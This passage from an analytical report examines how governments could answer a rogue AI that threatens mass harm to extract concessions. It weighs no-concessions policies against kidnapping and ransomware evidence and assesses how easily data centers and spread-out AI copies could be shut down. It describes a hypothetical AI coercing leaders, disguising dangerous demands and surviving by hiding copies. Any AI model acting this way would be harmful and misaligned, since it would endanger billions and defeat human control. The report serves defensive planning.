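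Some existing institutions could limit the damage from an attack, but they couldn't accept or refuse an AI's demand on behalf of governments. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) notes that a Chinese AI safety framework already recognizes loss of control as a danger, and suggests building on China's national emergency management system. Chatham House, a British think tank, points out that international organizations can activate their own crisis procedures without waiting for states to agree. For example, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, could extend its procedures to financial shocks caused by AI.

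### What to settle before a threat arrives

Governments would first need to agree on who decides whether a threat is real. Private companies hold most of the data on what AI systems can do and how they fail (Chatham House, 2026), and they decide for themselves how, when and what to report after an AI breaks out (Fischer and Presta, *AI Goes Off Script*, 2026). A joint team of inspectors would therefore need a right to that data, and rival governments would have to trust the team enough to act on its findings. Otherwise each government would form its own estimate of w, and the most frightened one might make a separate deal with the AI.

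They would also need to agree who speaks to the AI. The people on each end of a hotline must be able to understand a technical warning and get a decision from their leaders. When the United States and China discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024, the Americans sent technical experts, while the Chinese delegation included political and foreign policy officials. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls this a mismatch. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that without agencies able to evaluate models, set thresholds and authorize action, leaders will have created "a channel rather than a process".

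The AI could make private offers even if humanity had a single spokesperson. Governments could promise to tell one another about any offer they receive, and to compensate a country that turns down a valuable one. Companies and individual officials would also need a way to report offers and threats without being punished for receiving them.

The hardest question is who may concede. A country could reasonably make concessions on its own if it can take them back, such as supplying electricity to servers already on its territory. It should not be free to let the AI copy itself or build a new site, because other countries would bear most of the risk.

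A group of governments could require unanimity for irreversible concessions but only a majority for a short truce. If ten governments each had an independent 90% chance of supporting a proposal, all ten would support it about 35% of the time, and at least seven would support it about 99% of the time. A truce passed by majority vote would work only if the governments that opposed it also observed it, since any one of them could break it by attacking the AI's servers.

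These rules should also prevent any one leader from conceding alone, so that the AI gains less by threatening that person's life. A leader who receives such a threat could hand the decision to a deputy whose identity and location are secret. Officials would have to arrange this in person and on paper, because an AI that had compromised their communications could otherwise find the deputy.

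## Deciding whether to refuse all demands in advance

Governments could also settle their answer before any threat arrives, by adopting a no-concessions policy.

### Why refusing in advance might prevent threats

An AI that is certain people will refuse its demands gains nothing by threatening them. The threat would also reveal that the AI is hostile and lead governments to look for its weapon, so an AI that foresaw this would do better to stay quiet.

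In the earlier example, the AI would lose 40 times as much by using its weapon as it hoped to gain. With a 20% chance of refusal, it could threaten an attack with a probability of up to 10%. If a no-concessions policy raised the chance of refusal to 90%, that limit would fall to about 0.3%, which is too low to justify conceding anything important. The limit doesn't apply to an AI that is bluffing and never intends to attack, but that AI would still expose itself without gaining anything.

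Governments have tried this policy against kidnappers for decades. In a review for RAND, *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?*, Jenkins (2018) gives three reasons why it might not deter them: they may not know about the policy, they may not believe it, or they may want something other than a concession.

An AI would almost certainly know about a published policy of refusing all demands. Convincing it that the policy would hold would be harder, because it could also read about every time a government had broken such a policy. The single-weapon AI cares about concessions because it needs human work. But it might get some of what it wants even from a refusal, because it gains time if officials spend a week arguing about their reply instead of switching off servers.

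### Why the policy is hardest to keep when it matters most

A policy of refusing all demands is meant to prevent threats. If leaders receive a threat anyway, keeping to the policy may do far more harm than giving in.

The table shows how much a policy of refusal would have to reduce the number of threats to be worth having. It uses the earlier rule, in which D is the weapon's damage and losing control is twice as bad.

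| Demand and odds | Expected loss from refusing | Expected loss from conceding | Reduction in threats needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money that raises the chance of losing control by 1 point, main example | 0.15D | 0.07D | 53% |
| The same money, but the weapon is 90% likely to work and the AI 60% likely to attack after a refusal | 0.54D | 0.11D | 80% |
| The same money, with certain death after a refusal and safety after compliance | D | 0.02D | 98% |
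| Chips that raise the chance of losing control by 10 points, main example | 0.15D | 0.25D | None |

In the last row, people should refuse anyway, so they lose nothing by promising to, and the promise is easy to believe. In the third row, a policy of refusing all demands is worthwhile only if it prevents nearly every threat, and leaders facing a threat would have an overwhelming reason to abandon it. An AI that understood this would try to make its threat look as much as possible like the case in the third row.

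### Ignoring threats in decision theory

Some decision theorists think a rational agent should refuse even then. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, imagine a blackmailer with information that would cost her and her victim $1 million each if it came out. She can run a program that will publish it unless the victim pays her $1,000. She predicts the victim's response perfectly, and runs the program only if she predicts payment.

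Under causal decision theory, the standard view among many philosophers, people should choose an action based only on what it will cause from now on. Once the demand has arrived, paying $1,000 prevents a loss of $1 million, so by this theory the victim should pay. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the victim should instead choose the best policy for responding to such demands, because the blackmailer's prediction depends on that policy and only people who would pay receive the demand.

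The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz objected in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018) that this treats two questions as one. It may be wise to become the kind of person who refuses, but a person who has already received the demand will be much worse off for refusing it.

The argument for refusing also holds only if the blackmailer predicts her victims very accurately. Suppose she is wrong 1% of the time, both about people who would refuse and about people who would pay. People who refuse then lose $10,000 on average, because 1% of them receive the demand anyway and lose $1 million. People who pay lose only $990 on average. Refusing is better only if she is right more than 99.9% of the time. An AI trained on a vast amount of human writing might predict people better than any human blackmailer could, but nobody knows whether it could predict what a particular cabinet would do in an unprecedented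 emergency.

Both sides can also try to commit first, a danger Kokotajlo (2019) described in *The Commitment Races problem*. If an AI has irrevocably committed to punishing refusal, and people have irrevocably committed to refusing, the result is the disaster that both commitments were meant to avoid. People have one advantage in such a race because they can adopt their policy before any AI has a weapon.

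### What happened when governments refused kidnappers

The American policy began with an answer President Nixon gave at a press conference in March 1973. The Palestinian group Black September had seized diplomats in Khartoum and demanded, among other things, the release of Senator Robert Kennedy's killer. Nixon said the United States would not give in to blackmail. The kidnappers heard this on the news and murdered two Americans and a Belgian a few hours later. Jenkins writes that this response to one crisis then became general policy.

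*Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers* (Brandt, George and Sandler, 2016) provides the best evidence that refusing works. It compares kidnappings of citizens from three groups of countries: the United States and Britain, the rest of the European Union, and ten countries that reportedly paid ransoms. It uses a statistical model to find dates when the rate of kidnappings changed and to estimate how much kidnappers' earlier successes explained the changes. Depending on the group, these successes encouraged 64% to 87% more kidnappings from 2001 to 2013, and 26% to 57% more from 1978 to 2013.

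At the higher range, avoiding those concessions would have reduced kidnappings by about 39% to 47%, less than the 53% needed to justify refusing the money demand in the main example. The comparison is rough, partly because the ten paying countries conceded in only about a quarter of cases after 2000, and a change from usually conceding to never conceding might deter more.

New America's *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?*, however, found no clear link between a country's ransom policy and how many of its citizens were taken hostage. It examined 1,185 Westerners taken between 2001 and 2016, of whom 225 were from the United States, 148 from Italy, 143 from France and 137 from Britain. A 2015 study from the US military academy at West Point, which Jenkins reviews, found no discernible rise in kidnappings of French citizens, although the press often accused France of paying ransoms.

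Some of the disagreement comes from the comparisons between nationalities. Raw kidnapping counts don't show how many Americans or Italians were living in dangerous places, or how many more would have been kidnapped under another policy. Brandt and colleagues try to estimate the second number, but their explanation works only if kidnappers know a victim's nationality beforehand. Jenkins doubts that they often do, because many kidnappers take whoever is within reach. He also notes that some of the increase in kidnappings of Europeans came from al-Qaeda groups in former French North Africa, where Europeans were easier to find.

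The harm to hostages is clearer. In the West Point study, jihadist groups killed 47% of their American hostages and 12% of those from other Western countries. New America found that these groups freed eight in ten hostages from the European Union, compared with one in three Britons and one in four Americans. Hatred of the United States probably explains part of the difference, but refusing to pay does seem to make hostages more likely to be killed.

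Jenkins concludes that there is little historical evidence that the American policy reduced kidnappings, but better evidence that readily giving in encourages them. Brazil released 15 prisoners in exchange for the American ambassador in 1969, and 70 for the Swiss ambassador, who was kidnapped at the end of 1970. Argentina's government refused to negotiate, so guerrillas kidnapped company executives instead, and their demands rose from tens of thousands of dollars to tens of millions. If governments refused an AI's demands, it might likewise turn to companies.

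Catching kidnappers mattered more than whether families paid them. American families have routinely paid ransoms for relatives kidnapped in the United States, yet such kidnappings stayed uncommon because the police usually caught the kidnappers. By analogy, an AI might worry more about a good chance that people would find its weapon than about a promise to refuse its demands.

### How often governments break their own policy

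After 1973, the official policy of the United States was to refuse all concessions to terrorists. Yet in Brandt and colleagues' data, someone made a concession in 23.1% of cases involving American hostages between 1978 and 2000, though some of those concessions came from other governments. The figure fell to 10.7% for 2001 to 2013, so the policy had become firmer but was still not absolute.

The most famous breach came in the 1980s, when the Reagan administration secretly sold arms to Iran so that Iran would persuade its Lebanese allies to release American hostages. The allies released some but kidnapped more, which gave them new hostages to trade. During a hijacking in 1985, the United States said it had conceded nothing, but it had promised not to retaliate against Lebanon. Israel denied during the talks that its prisoners were connected to the hostages, then released about 700 prisoners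 once the hostages were free.

Other governments are even more flexible. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *US government will not pay ransom*, European leaders give in to public pressure and pay ransoms, sometimes of many millions of dollars, but deny doing so. *Four Myths About Ransoms*, which argues that governments should pay, notes that most countries with a no-concessions policy apply it case by case.

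This record would make it hard to convince an AI that governments would refuse its demands. It could see that they make secret exceptions, or let someone else concede, to save a few hostages, and would reasonably expect them to do the same to save a few billion people. A secret concession also has the drawbacks of both policies, because other potential threateners may learn of it while the public still believes that refusal is working.

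Paying openly can also invite more demands. In the 1790s the American Congress sent $1 million to free ships and crews held by pirates from Algiers, and pirates from Tripoli promptly demanded a payment too. Pirates took another 700 Americans over the next twenty years, according to War on the Rocks.

### What happened when ransomware victims stopped paying

Ransomware gangs, which lock or steal victims' files and demand money, provide a much larger test of refusal because so many victims have stopped paying. The share who paid fell from 78.9% in 2022 to 28.8% in 2025, according to the analysis firm Chainalysis, cited in Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low*. The number of attacks that gangs claimed rose by 50% over 2025.

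Both trends continued in 2026. The security firm GuidePoint reported that 21% of its clients who negotiated with gangs in the third quarter paid, down from 50% a year earlier, though this covered only 29 cases (Hinton, 2026, *Fewer Ransomware Victims Pay. Those Who Do Pay More, GuidePoint Finds*). The average payment rose 34% to $321,000. By another count, there were a record 2,830 victims in the same quarter (Pogorelec, 2026, *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay*).

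Refusing to pay ransomware gangs has not yet made attacks less common, though there might have been even more if everyone had kept paying. Gangs also tend to publish the names of victims who refuse, so a fall in payments can raise the number of known victims. A gang can attack hundreds of companies cheaply and profit if a few pay. The single-weapon AI can't work this way, because each threat puts its survival at risk, so it should be easier to discourage.

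Victims' refusal to pay made one kind of extortion unprofitable for the criminal gang CL0P. The gang stole data from many companies at once through flaws in software they all used, then threatened to publish it. Coveware is a firm that helps victims respond, and its *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite* (2026) estimates that about 25% paid in the first campaign in 2021, about 20% in a second in early 2023, and only about 2.5% later that year. None of the victims Coveware handled paid in 2024.

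Those companies refused because they had learned that paying achieved very little, not because they had a policy of refusing on principle. Even if they paid, they still had to tell regulators about the theft and couldn't check that the gang had deleted the data. Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026) recounts that when police took over the systems of the gang LockBit in 2024, they found data it had promised to delete. Coveware's *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026) reports that chat logs leaked from another gang in the autumn of 2026 named several victims who had paid to keep their cases secret.

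Coveware expects some gangs to return to locking files because victims have a stronger reason to pay when their systems no longer work. If people became good at refusing weak threats, an AI would similarly have a reason to make a stronger one.

### Laws against paying

*On the Economics of Ransomware* (2017) explains why governments might forbid victims to pay. In its game-theory model, each organization decides for itself how much to spend on backups and whether to pay, and as a group they end up considerably worse off than they could be. A company that pays gets its files back, but the ransom gives the gang more money to attack others.

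North Carolina banned its public bodies from paying ransomware demands in April 2022, and Florida soon followed. StateScoop's *Time will tell if states’ ransomware payment bans curb threat* described the effect as unknown at the time. Pennsylvania's Senate approved a bill that would ban payments from public funds unless the governor authorized them, according to Hunton's *North Carolina becomes first state to prohibit public entities from paying ransoms*. With an exception like that, attackers would know they had to frighten the governor.

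On December 3, 2026, the British government announced a wider ban on ransom payments, covering hospitals, schools, councils and operators of critical infrastructure such as power stations. The Cabinet Office's *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware* (2026) says the ban will make these organisations less attractive targets. But the government won't publish a full list of the infrastructure operators covered. *UK moves forward on ransomware ban, waters down reporting requirements* (Martin, 2026) reports that a spokesperson did not answer when asked how the ban could deter attackers who can't tell which victims are allowed to pay.

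Jamie MacColl, a researcher at the British defence institute RUSI, doubts that most criminals will take notice of a partial ban on paying ransoms to hackers. He thinks only a complete ban would probably get their attention (RUSI, *Businesses banned from paying hackers’ ransoms to target cybercrime*, 2025). He also warned that the partial ban could leave infrastructure operators no less likely to be attacked and make it harder for them to recover.

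An AI would probably study a law against giving in to threats more carefully than a criminal gang would. But governments would also have to keep to the law in an emergency. Mondaq's *UK government looks set to introduce ransomware payment ban and mandatory reporting* notes that the proposals prompted calls for exceptions where lives or national security are at risk. A threat from an AI with a weapon of mass harm would always fall under those exceptions.

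### Public resolve after an attack

Whether leaders keep a promise to refuse depends partly on how much suffering the public will tolerate. During the Second World War, many commanders expected bombed populations to force their governments to surrender. In 1945 the United States Strategic Bombing Survey, a large official study, found that bombing had badly lowered German morale but that people kept working as long as they had the means, which it attributed partly to the power of a police state.

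Its 1946 report on Japan found that 64% of people had felt personally unable to go on with the war at some point before the surrender. Most of them blamed the air attacks. Yet the government kept fighting until after the atomic bombings, which shows that a public can lose its will to resist long before its leaders do.

The political scientist Robert Pape compared 33 bombing campaigns in *Bombing to Win* (1996) and concluded that punishing civilians rarely forces a government to give up anything important. Bombing worked better when it convinced leaders that their military plans would fail. Using statistical tests, Horowitz and Reiter similarly found in *When Does Aerial Bombing Work?* (2001) that coercion succeeded more often when the target's military was more vulnerable, while the vulnerability of its civilians made no clear difference.

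Pape recognized that his reasoning does not extend to every weapon. He thought conventional bombing usually failed because it couldn't hurt a modern nation enough to outweigh what the nation was fighting for, whereas nuclear weapons could. The Survey counted at least 305,000 civilians killed in the bombing of Germany, less than half a percent of the population. A weapon that killed a billion people would kill about one in eight people worldwide.

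Studies of terrorism are more divided. Gould and Klor (2010), in *Does Terrorism Work?*, compared parts of Israel that suffered different numbers of attacks between 1988 and 2006. Local attacks made Israelis more willing to give up territory to the Palestinians, but beyond a certain number, further attacks made them less willing. People in areas that suffered attacks were also more likely to vote for right-wing parties, but those parties moved to the left.

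*The Political Effectiveness of Terrorism Revisited* (Abrahms, 2012) studied 125 campaigns by armed groups and found that attacking civilians made governments less likely to concede. The two findings can both be true, because attacks might make some voters more willing to compromise while convincing their government that it can't trust the attackers to honor a compromise.

Attacks can also make people want revenge. In *Cyber Terrorism and Public Support for Retaliation* (2022), Shandler and colleagues showed people in the United States, Britain and Israel fictional news reports of attacks. Cyberattacks produced strong support for retaliation only when they killed people, mostly because those lethal attacks made viewers angry.

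### Public resolve before an attack

Most of this evidence concerns people who have already suffered an attack. They are angry, and giving in can't restore what they have lost. People who have only been threatened can still avoid all of the harm, so they may be more willing to concede. An AI with a single weapon would need people to give in before it used the weapon.

Evidence about this stage is thinner. As Palestinian rockets gained range, they threatened more Israeli towns. Getmansky and Zeitzoff (2014), in *Terrorism and Voting*, found that right-wing parties' vote share was two to six percentage points higher in places within range. This suggests that the threat made voters less conciliatory, but the inference is weaker if right-wing parties had become more willing to compromise, as Gould and Klor found. Many of these places had also been hit, so the study doesn't isolate the effect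 of a threat that hasn't been carried out.

Dill, Howlett and Müller-Crepon tested a nuclear threat more directly in *At Any Cost* (2024). In July 2022 they asked Ukrainians to choose between hypothetical strategies that differed in how much territory and independence Ukraine would keep, how many people would die, and how likely a Russian nuclear strike was. Respondents strongly opposed giving Russia land or political control, even when doing so would have reduced deaths or the nuclear risk.

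In the American survey about a Chinese demand for islands, by contrast, respondents were more willing to concede to a stronger China. The Ukrainians were defending their own country against an invader, while the Americans were considering someone else's islands. People might therefore resist an AI that openly demanded control over them but give in to one that asked for chips, even if the chips eventually gave it the same control.

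Surveys can't reproduce the fear of a real threat, and none of the respondents faced the death of most of humanity. The public might also have little say. If an AI gave leaders two days to answer in secret, the leaders' own willingness to refuse would matter more than anyone else's.

### What changes when the threat could kill most people

Refusing to pay ransom sacrifices a few hostages to protect a larger number of people from future kidnappers. If a weapon could kill most of humanity, more people would be at risk today than a reputation for firmness might later protect, unless one counts future generations.

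A reputation for refusing demands is useful only if there will be later threats to discourage. Dorf on Law's *Pirates and Negotiations* (2008) imagines that India could end terrorism against it by giving up Kashmir, and that nobody would make further demands. Conceding would then be rational for India, even though it would look like rewarding terrorists. Similarly, if a confrontation with an AI were the only one leaders would ever face, they would have no later threats to discourage by refusing.

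This weakens the reason for keeping the policy once the AI has made its threat, but not the reason for adopting it beforehand. People can deter even a single threat if the AI believes they will refuse. The AI can work out that leaders would gain nothing later by standing firm, so it needs some other reason to believe they will. Leaders might consider surrender morally unthinkable, or the law might leave nobody with the authority to concede quickly.

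The assumption that there will be no second threat is also doubtful, since the same AI could return with a larger demand and other AIs might acquire such weapons.

### Three possible policies

People could refuse every demand, decide each case when it arises, or refuse only demands that would make the AI stronger.

| Policy | What speaks for it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Always refuse | Deters most if the AI believes it, and leaves no line to argue about | Leaders may break it when the threat is most convincing |
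| Decide case by case | Lets leaders use what they learn about the weapon and the AI | Invites threats, and rewards an AI for looking dangerous |
| Refuse only what strengthens the AI | Leaves the AI an alternative to attacking, and is easier to keep | The AI may disguise a dangerous demand as a harmless one |

If people decide case by case, an AI that knows how they decide can exploit this. In the main example, people should accept any concession with a loss below 0.1D, so a well-informed AI would demand one just under that limit. Conceding would still leave a residual risk of 0.05D, so people would expect to lose almost as much by conceding as by refusing. Their flexibility would gain them almost nothing and would encourage the threat. Flexibility helps more if the AI doesn't know their limit and asks for less to be safe.

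The selective policy could do better by limiting what the AI can ask for. Suppose it lets people keep supplying electricity to servers the AI already uses, and that this raises the chance of losing control by half a percentage point. If the AI settled for that, the expected loss would be 0.01D plus the residual 0.05D, or 0.06D, compared with 0.15D for refusing everything. The selective policy would then be better than refusing everything unless it led to more than two and a half times as many threats. It would lose much of this advantage if the AI took the electricity but remained just as likely to attack over the chips it didn't get.

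Leaders would also find the selective policy easier to keep, and an AI would have more reason to believe it, because refusing is usually already the better choice in the cases it covers. To make the policy clearer, governments could publish a list of forbidden concessions, such as letting the AI copy itself elsewhere or removing its off-switch. They should not keep parts of the list secret, as Britain plans to do with the operators its ban covers, because a secret rule can't deter anyone. Money would be the hardest concession to classify.

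The selective policy looks best for dealing with an AI that still depends on people. Always refusing would be better if governments could make the promise believable, but their record with hostages suggests that they can't. Even the selective policy might fail if leaders became nearly certain that refusing meant most of their citizens would die. They would be less likely to reach that point if they could also make the AI fear the consequences of attacking.

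## Assessing how vulnerable data centers are

The most obvious thing people could threaten is the AI's data centers. Whether losing them would deter an AI is a separate question, but the threat means little unless people could stop the AI's computers quickly. That depends mostly on how many sites the AI runs on and whether people know where they are.

### What a large AI data center needs

A large AI data center is a group of warehouses full of specialized chips. The chips need constant electricity, nearly all of which turns into heat, so they need constant cooling too. Network cables connect the chips to the outside world. Technicians need spare parts to replace the ones that fail.

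How quickly an AI would stop depends on what its data center loses. If the power fails and nobody starts the backup generators, the chips stop within minutes. If the cooling fails, they soon overheat and have to shut down. Cutting the network leaves the AI running but unable to do much outside the building. Without staff and spare parts, a site might run for months or years as more of its equipment broke.

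*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) lists five kinds of infrastructure that an AI would need to operate worldwide: data centers, networks, power systems, factories and robots. Losing any one of them would limit the AI, although some of them might be enough to keep it running in one region. The single-weapon AI has no robots, so it also needs people.

### How concentrated the largest sites are

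The largest AI data center in November 2026 was the one Amazon runs for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). Its computing hardware can draw about 1,037 megawatts, while the city of San Diego uses about 800 on average. SpaceX's Colossus 2 came next at about 946 megawatts, followed by OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, at about 824. Cooling and other overheads typically add 20% to 40% at peak. About one in five of these estimates is wrong by a factor of more than 1.4, so the true order of the top three could be different.

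Sites this large are hard to hide. Epoch AI, a research group without a spy agency's resources, finds them using satellite images, building permits and company announcements. It often estimates their power from the cooling equipment visible from above. Smaller sites are harder to find, especially those using less than 100 megawatts.

Those smaller sites matter because together they probably hold much of the world's AI computing capacity. In *Largest AI Data Center*, Epoch estimates that the sites it tracked held only 26% of that capacity at the end of March 2026. Epoch looks for the biggest sites first, so most of the rest is probably in smaller or older data centers. Destroying every tracked site would have left about three quarters of the world's capacity intact.

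The computing capacity of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI, and Microsoft plans a site in Wisconsin that would draw about 2,263 megawatts by 2028. An AI that needed a site of that size could run in very few places. But running one copy of a model takes far less computing power than training it or running a million copies. Destroying the largest sites would therefore greatly reduce how much an AI could do, but eliminating it would take further destruction.

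### The Iranian strikes on Amazon's data centers

In March 2026, Iran showed that a few drones can damage a data center. It was retaliating for American and Israeli attacks, and its Revolutionary Guards later said they had targeted Amazon for supporting the American military.

Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, divides each of its regions into availability zones, which are separate data centers meant to back each other up. On March 1, what Amazon at first called only "objects" hit one of the three zones in the United Arab Emirates and started a fire. 404 Media reported that the fire department shut off both the mains power and the generators, and that Amazon had to wait for permission to turn the power back on. Amazon soon confirmed that drones had directly struck two of its facilities in the UAE. Another drone had landed close enough to damage a facility in Bahrain.

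Besides the damage from the explosions, water from the fire suppression systems flooded equipment, and cooling systems broke down, according to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon’s Middle East data centers damaged by Iran drone and missile attacks*.

At first the third UAE zone kept working normally, apart from some services that relied on the other two (w.media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes*). But many customers had planned for losing only one zone, as in an ordinary fire or power cut. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains that losing two at once made those plans inadequate and caused outages in basic services such as storage and databases.

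More strikes followed, and in April Amazon lost a second zone in Bahrain, which took the whole region offline. At the end of that month, its status page still listed 31 disrupted services across the two countries, and Amazon expected repairs to take several months. In July Iran claimed to have destroyed the Bahrain site with cruise missiles, though Amazon had moved its operations elsewhere in early April (Morales, 2026, *Amazon data center in Bahrain struck and destroyed by Iranian cruise missiles*).

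The estimate of "several months" turned out to be optimistic. *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (Markovic, 2026) reports Amazon's September 15 announcement that it could not recover data stored only in Bahrain or only in one of the UAE zones. Amazon was still working on the other two UAE zones and replacing damaged equipment, and it promised the next update on Bahrain for early 2027.

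Yet most customers were running again long before then. They restored backups in other regions or copied whatever data they could still reach (Haranas, 2026, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). Amazon's cloud business as a whole hardly suffered, with revenue of $42.2 billion in the second quarter, its highest annual rate so far.

The strikes might well have destroyed an AI whose only copy was in the Bahrain region. An AI with a second copy on another continent, and chips there to run it, would have lost some computing power but kept operating. The strikes are good evidence that an attacker can put a data center out of action for half a year or more, but they provide little evidence of how hard it would be to find and stop every copy of an AI.

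The comparison with Amazon also understates what people could do to a rogue AI. Iran had to use drones because it could not order anyone in the UAE to turn off the power, but a government can order that on its own territory, as the fire department did on the first day. Amazon was also trying hard to repair its sites, with plenty of money and help from local authorities, whereas a rogue AI would have to persuade or force people to repair a data center that their own government had just shut down.

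### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Governments have considered attacking data centers mainly as a way to stop one another. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a theory of deterrence based on this idea. They called it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang then headed the data company Scale AI.

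*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that no great power can safely let a rival build an AI far more capable than people. The rival may be able to dominate everyone else if the project succeeds, and everyone is in danger if its builders lose control of the AI. Other states therefore have reason to sabotage the project, and data centers are expensive, exposed and slow to replace. A state that knows this may decide not to race for such an AI.

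The sabotage would come in steps:

1. Spies find out how far the rival's project has got.
2. Hackers or insiders secretly spoil its training runs.
3. If that isn't enough, the state openly launches cyberattacks on the power plants or cooling systems that the data centers need.
4. As a last resort short of a wider war, it bombs the data centers.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want states to make these steps clear to each other in advance, so that nobody mistakes sabotage for the start of a war. They also suggest building data centers far from cities, so that a strike would kill fewer people.

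Critics doubt that the theory would work in practice. A state that expects strikes can protect its data centers or hide some of them. After the Iranian attacks, the UAE began considering underground data centers, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. Hiding a large site would probably be difficult, since Epoch has succeeded in finding such sites and even a buried data center has to release its heat. But protecting a known site might still make it much harder to destroy.

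It is also hard to know when to attack. Satellite images don't show which model a data center is running, and one site may serve many users at once. A rival might make its most important advance through better software, without putting up new buildings that others could notice. A state could therefore attack too late, or attack because of a false alarm.

The most serious criticism is that bombing data centers in a nuclear-armed country could start a nuclear war, so the rival may not believe the threat. Schelling's credibility problem applies to a state making this threat, just as it does to the AI. The Iranian strikes show that a state already at war will attack data centers. They don't settle whether a state would do so in peacetime to stop a research project, which would be much more surprising.

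Escalation is less of a problem when the target is a rogue AI. If the AI is running in Texas, the American government can cut its power without attacking anyone. But if it is running in China, the United States would have to get China's agreement or risk a war, and the AI would benefit if the two governments hesitated.

### How long attacks would delay a rival

Even a successful attack might not delay a determined state for long. Suppose a country has 100 units of computing capacity and is on course to double it every year. An attack destroys 90 units but leaves its chip suppliers and construction sites alone. A year later the country has added the 100 units it had planned to add, so it has 110, more than before the attack, and is about ten months behind schedule. After another year it has 310 units instead of 400 and is only about four months behind.

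A more detailed simulation of attacks on American and Chinese computing power had a similar result. Destroying between half and nine tenths of a country's existing chips did little to delay its building an extremely capable AI. Attacking the chip factories caused a delay up to nearly ten times as long, but only if the attack came early. By the time anyone had clear evidence of a dangerous AI, the country would already have installed most of the chips it needed.

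In that simulation, attacks launched less than a year before such an AI would have arrived delayed it by at most three years. A serious delay required hitting several dozen targets, some of them in a nuclear power's territory. The victim could also make up much of the loss by giving most of its surviving chips to its leading AI company. These results depend heavily on assumptions about how fast AI software will improve.

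Recovery would be much harder for a rogue AI than for a state. The state in these examples keeps buying chips and building data centers, and Epoch AI's *AI data centers* notes that the largest sites now go from empty land to operation in under two years. People would presumably stop selling chips to an AI that had threatened to kill a billion of them, unless it could deceive or coerce them. If the AI lost 90 of its 100 units, it might still have only ten a year later, and fewer as those wore out.

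On the other hand, the AI may need less computing power than a state racing to train the best model. If it only wants to survive and keep its threat going, it could manage with a small fraction as much. So an attack that would ruin a national AI program might leave a rogue AI weaker but still dangerous.

People could rebuild any data centers they destroyed, which lowers the cost of attacking them. Amazon's latest campus in Louisiana will cost $6 billion, which is tiny compared with the harm a weapon of this kind could do. People would lose even less if they turned the site off instead of blowing it up.

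### If the AI has spread around the world

All this becomes much harder if the AI is running in many countries and people don't know where. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), RAND's Michael Vermeer studied three measures for that situation that might reach the whole world and that the United States could perhaps take alone at short notice. He found serious problems with all of them.

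**Electromagnetic pulse.** Nuclear explosions high above the Earth produce pulses that can damage electronics over a wide area. Nobody knows how badly they would damage a modern data center, because buildings provide some protection and the only real test would be to set off such an explosion. Vermeer estimates that reaching a tenth of the world's land with strong pulses could take about 150 explosions. These explosions could cripple the power grids that people need to survive and to fight the AI. Other nuclear powers might also mistake them for the start of a nuclear attack and respond with nuclear weapons.

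**Internet shutdown.** The internet is designed to keep working when parts of it fail. It has more than 1,000 major connection points and more than 600 undersea cables in use or planned, and many companies and countries control them. Vermeer thinks physically disconnecting all of it in time would be impossible. More limited measures might slow the AI's spread, but they would disrupt banking, emergency services and much else. They would not remove the AI from computers it was already on, and people would then have to hunt for it without the internet.

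**Specialized AI.** People could release a limited AI program that competes with the rogue AI for computing power, or one that finds and deletes it. Vermeer considers this more likely to work than the other two options, and it would do less damage. People could also run such a program on whole data centers, while the rogue AI might have only the computing power it could steal. But nobody has built a program that could do this. Strict limits might cause it to lose to the rogue AI, but with enough freedom to win, it might get out of control itself.

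Vermeer suggests that several measures together would work better than one, but he doubts that even this would be enough. He concludes that governments should plan joint action before a crisis, since they would probably have to rely on many coordinated local responses. Above all, he concludes that they should prevent the situation from arising.

His pessimism applies only partly to the single-weapon AI. He assumes an AI that can survive without human maintenance, which this one can't. He also left out local measures, such as cutting the power to particular data centers, because he was looking for options with global reach. He thinks such measures would probably be better than an electromagnetic pulse where officials know the targets.

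Gruetzemacher divides the response to the AI into containment, which means taking away the infrastructure it runs on, and neutralization, which means eliminating it before anyone turns that infrastructure back on. If people skip the second step, a surviving copy may start again when the power returns. After a wide blackout, people would be under great pressure to skip it, because hospitals, water systems and food supplies all need electricity. In his most severe category, governments shut down power and production and accept catastrophic damage to their own societies, which makes sense only if the alternative is worse.

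### One known site, several known sites, or unknown copies

In an earlier example, the loss from leaving the AI alone ranged from 0.06D to 0.6D, where D is the weapon's damage, depending on how well a shutdown would work. The evidence about data centers helps explain that range.

Suppose, as in that example, that shutting down every copy of the AI would cut the chance of losing control from 40% to 10%, but that the chance stays at 40% if even one copy survives. The expected loss from agreeing not to interfere is then 0.6D times the chance that a shutdown would have stopped every copy.

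The table assumes that people have a 95% chance of stopping the AI at any site they know about, and an 80% chance of finding and stopping a copy whose location they don't know. These figures are guesses. The table also assumes that each attempt succeeds or fails independently of the others.

| Where the AI is | What people have to do | Main cost of a shutdown | Chance of stopping every copy | Cost of agreeing not to interfere |
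|---|---|---|---|---|
| One known site | Cut the power, or destroy the site if that fails | Up to a few billion dollars, and services for other users | 95% | 0.57D |
| Ten known sites | Do the same at all ten at about the same time, perhaps in several countries | Tens of billions of dollars, and a risk of conflict between states | 60% | 0.36D |
| Ten copies in unknown places | Search for every copy, or shut down networks and power over wide areas | Possibly catastrophic | 11% | 0.06D |

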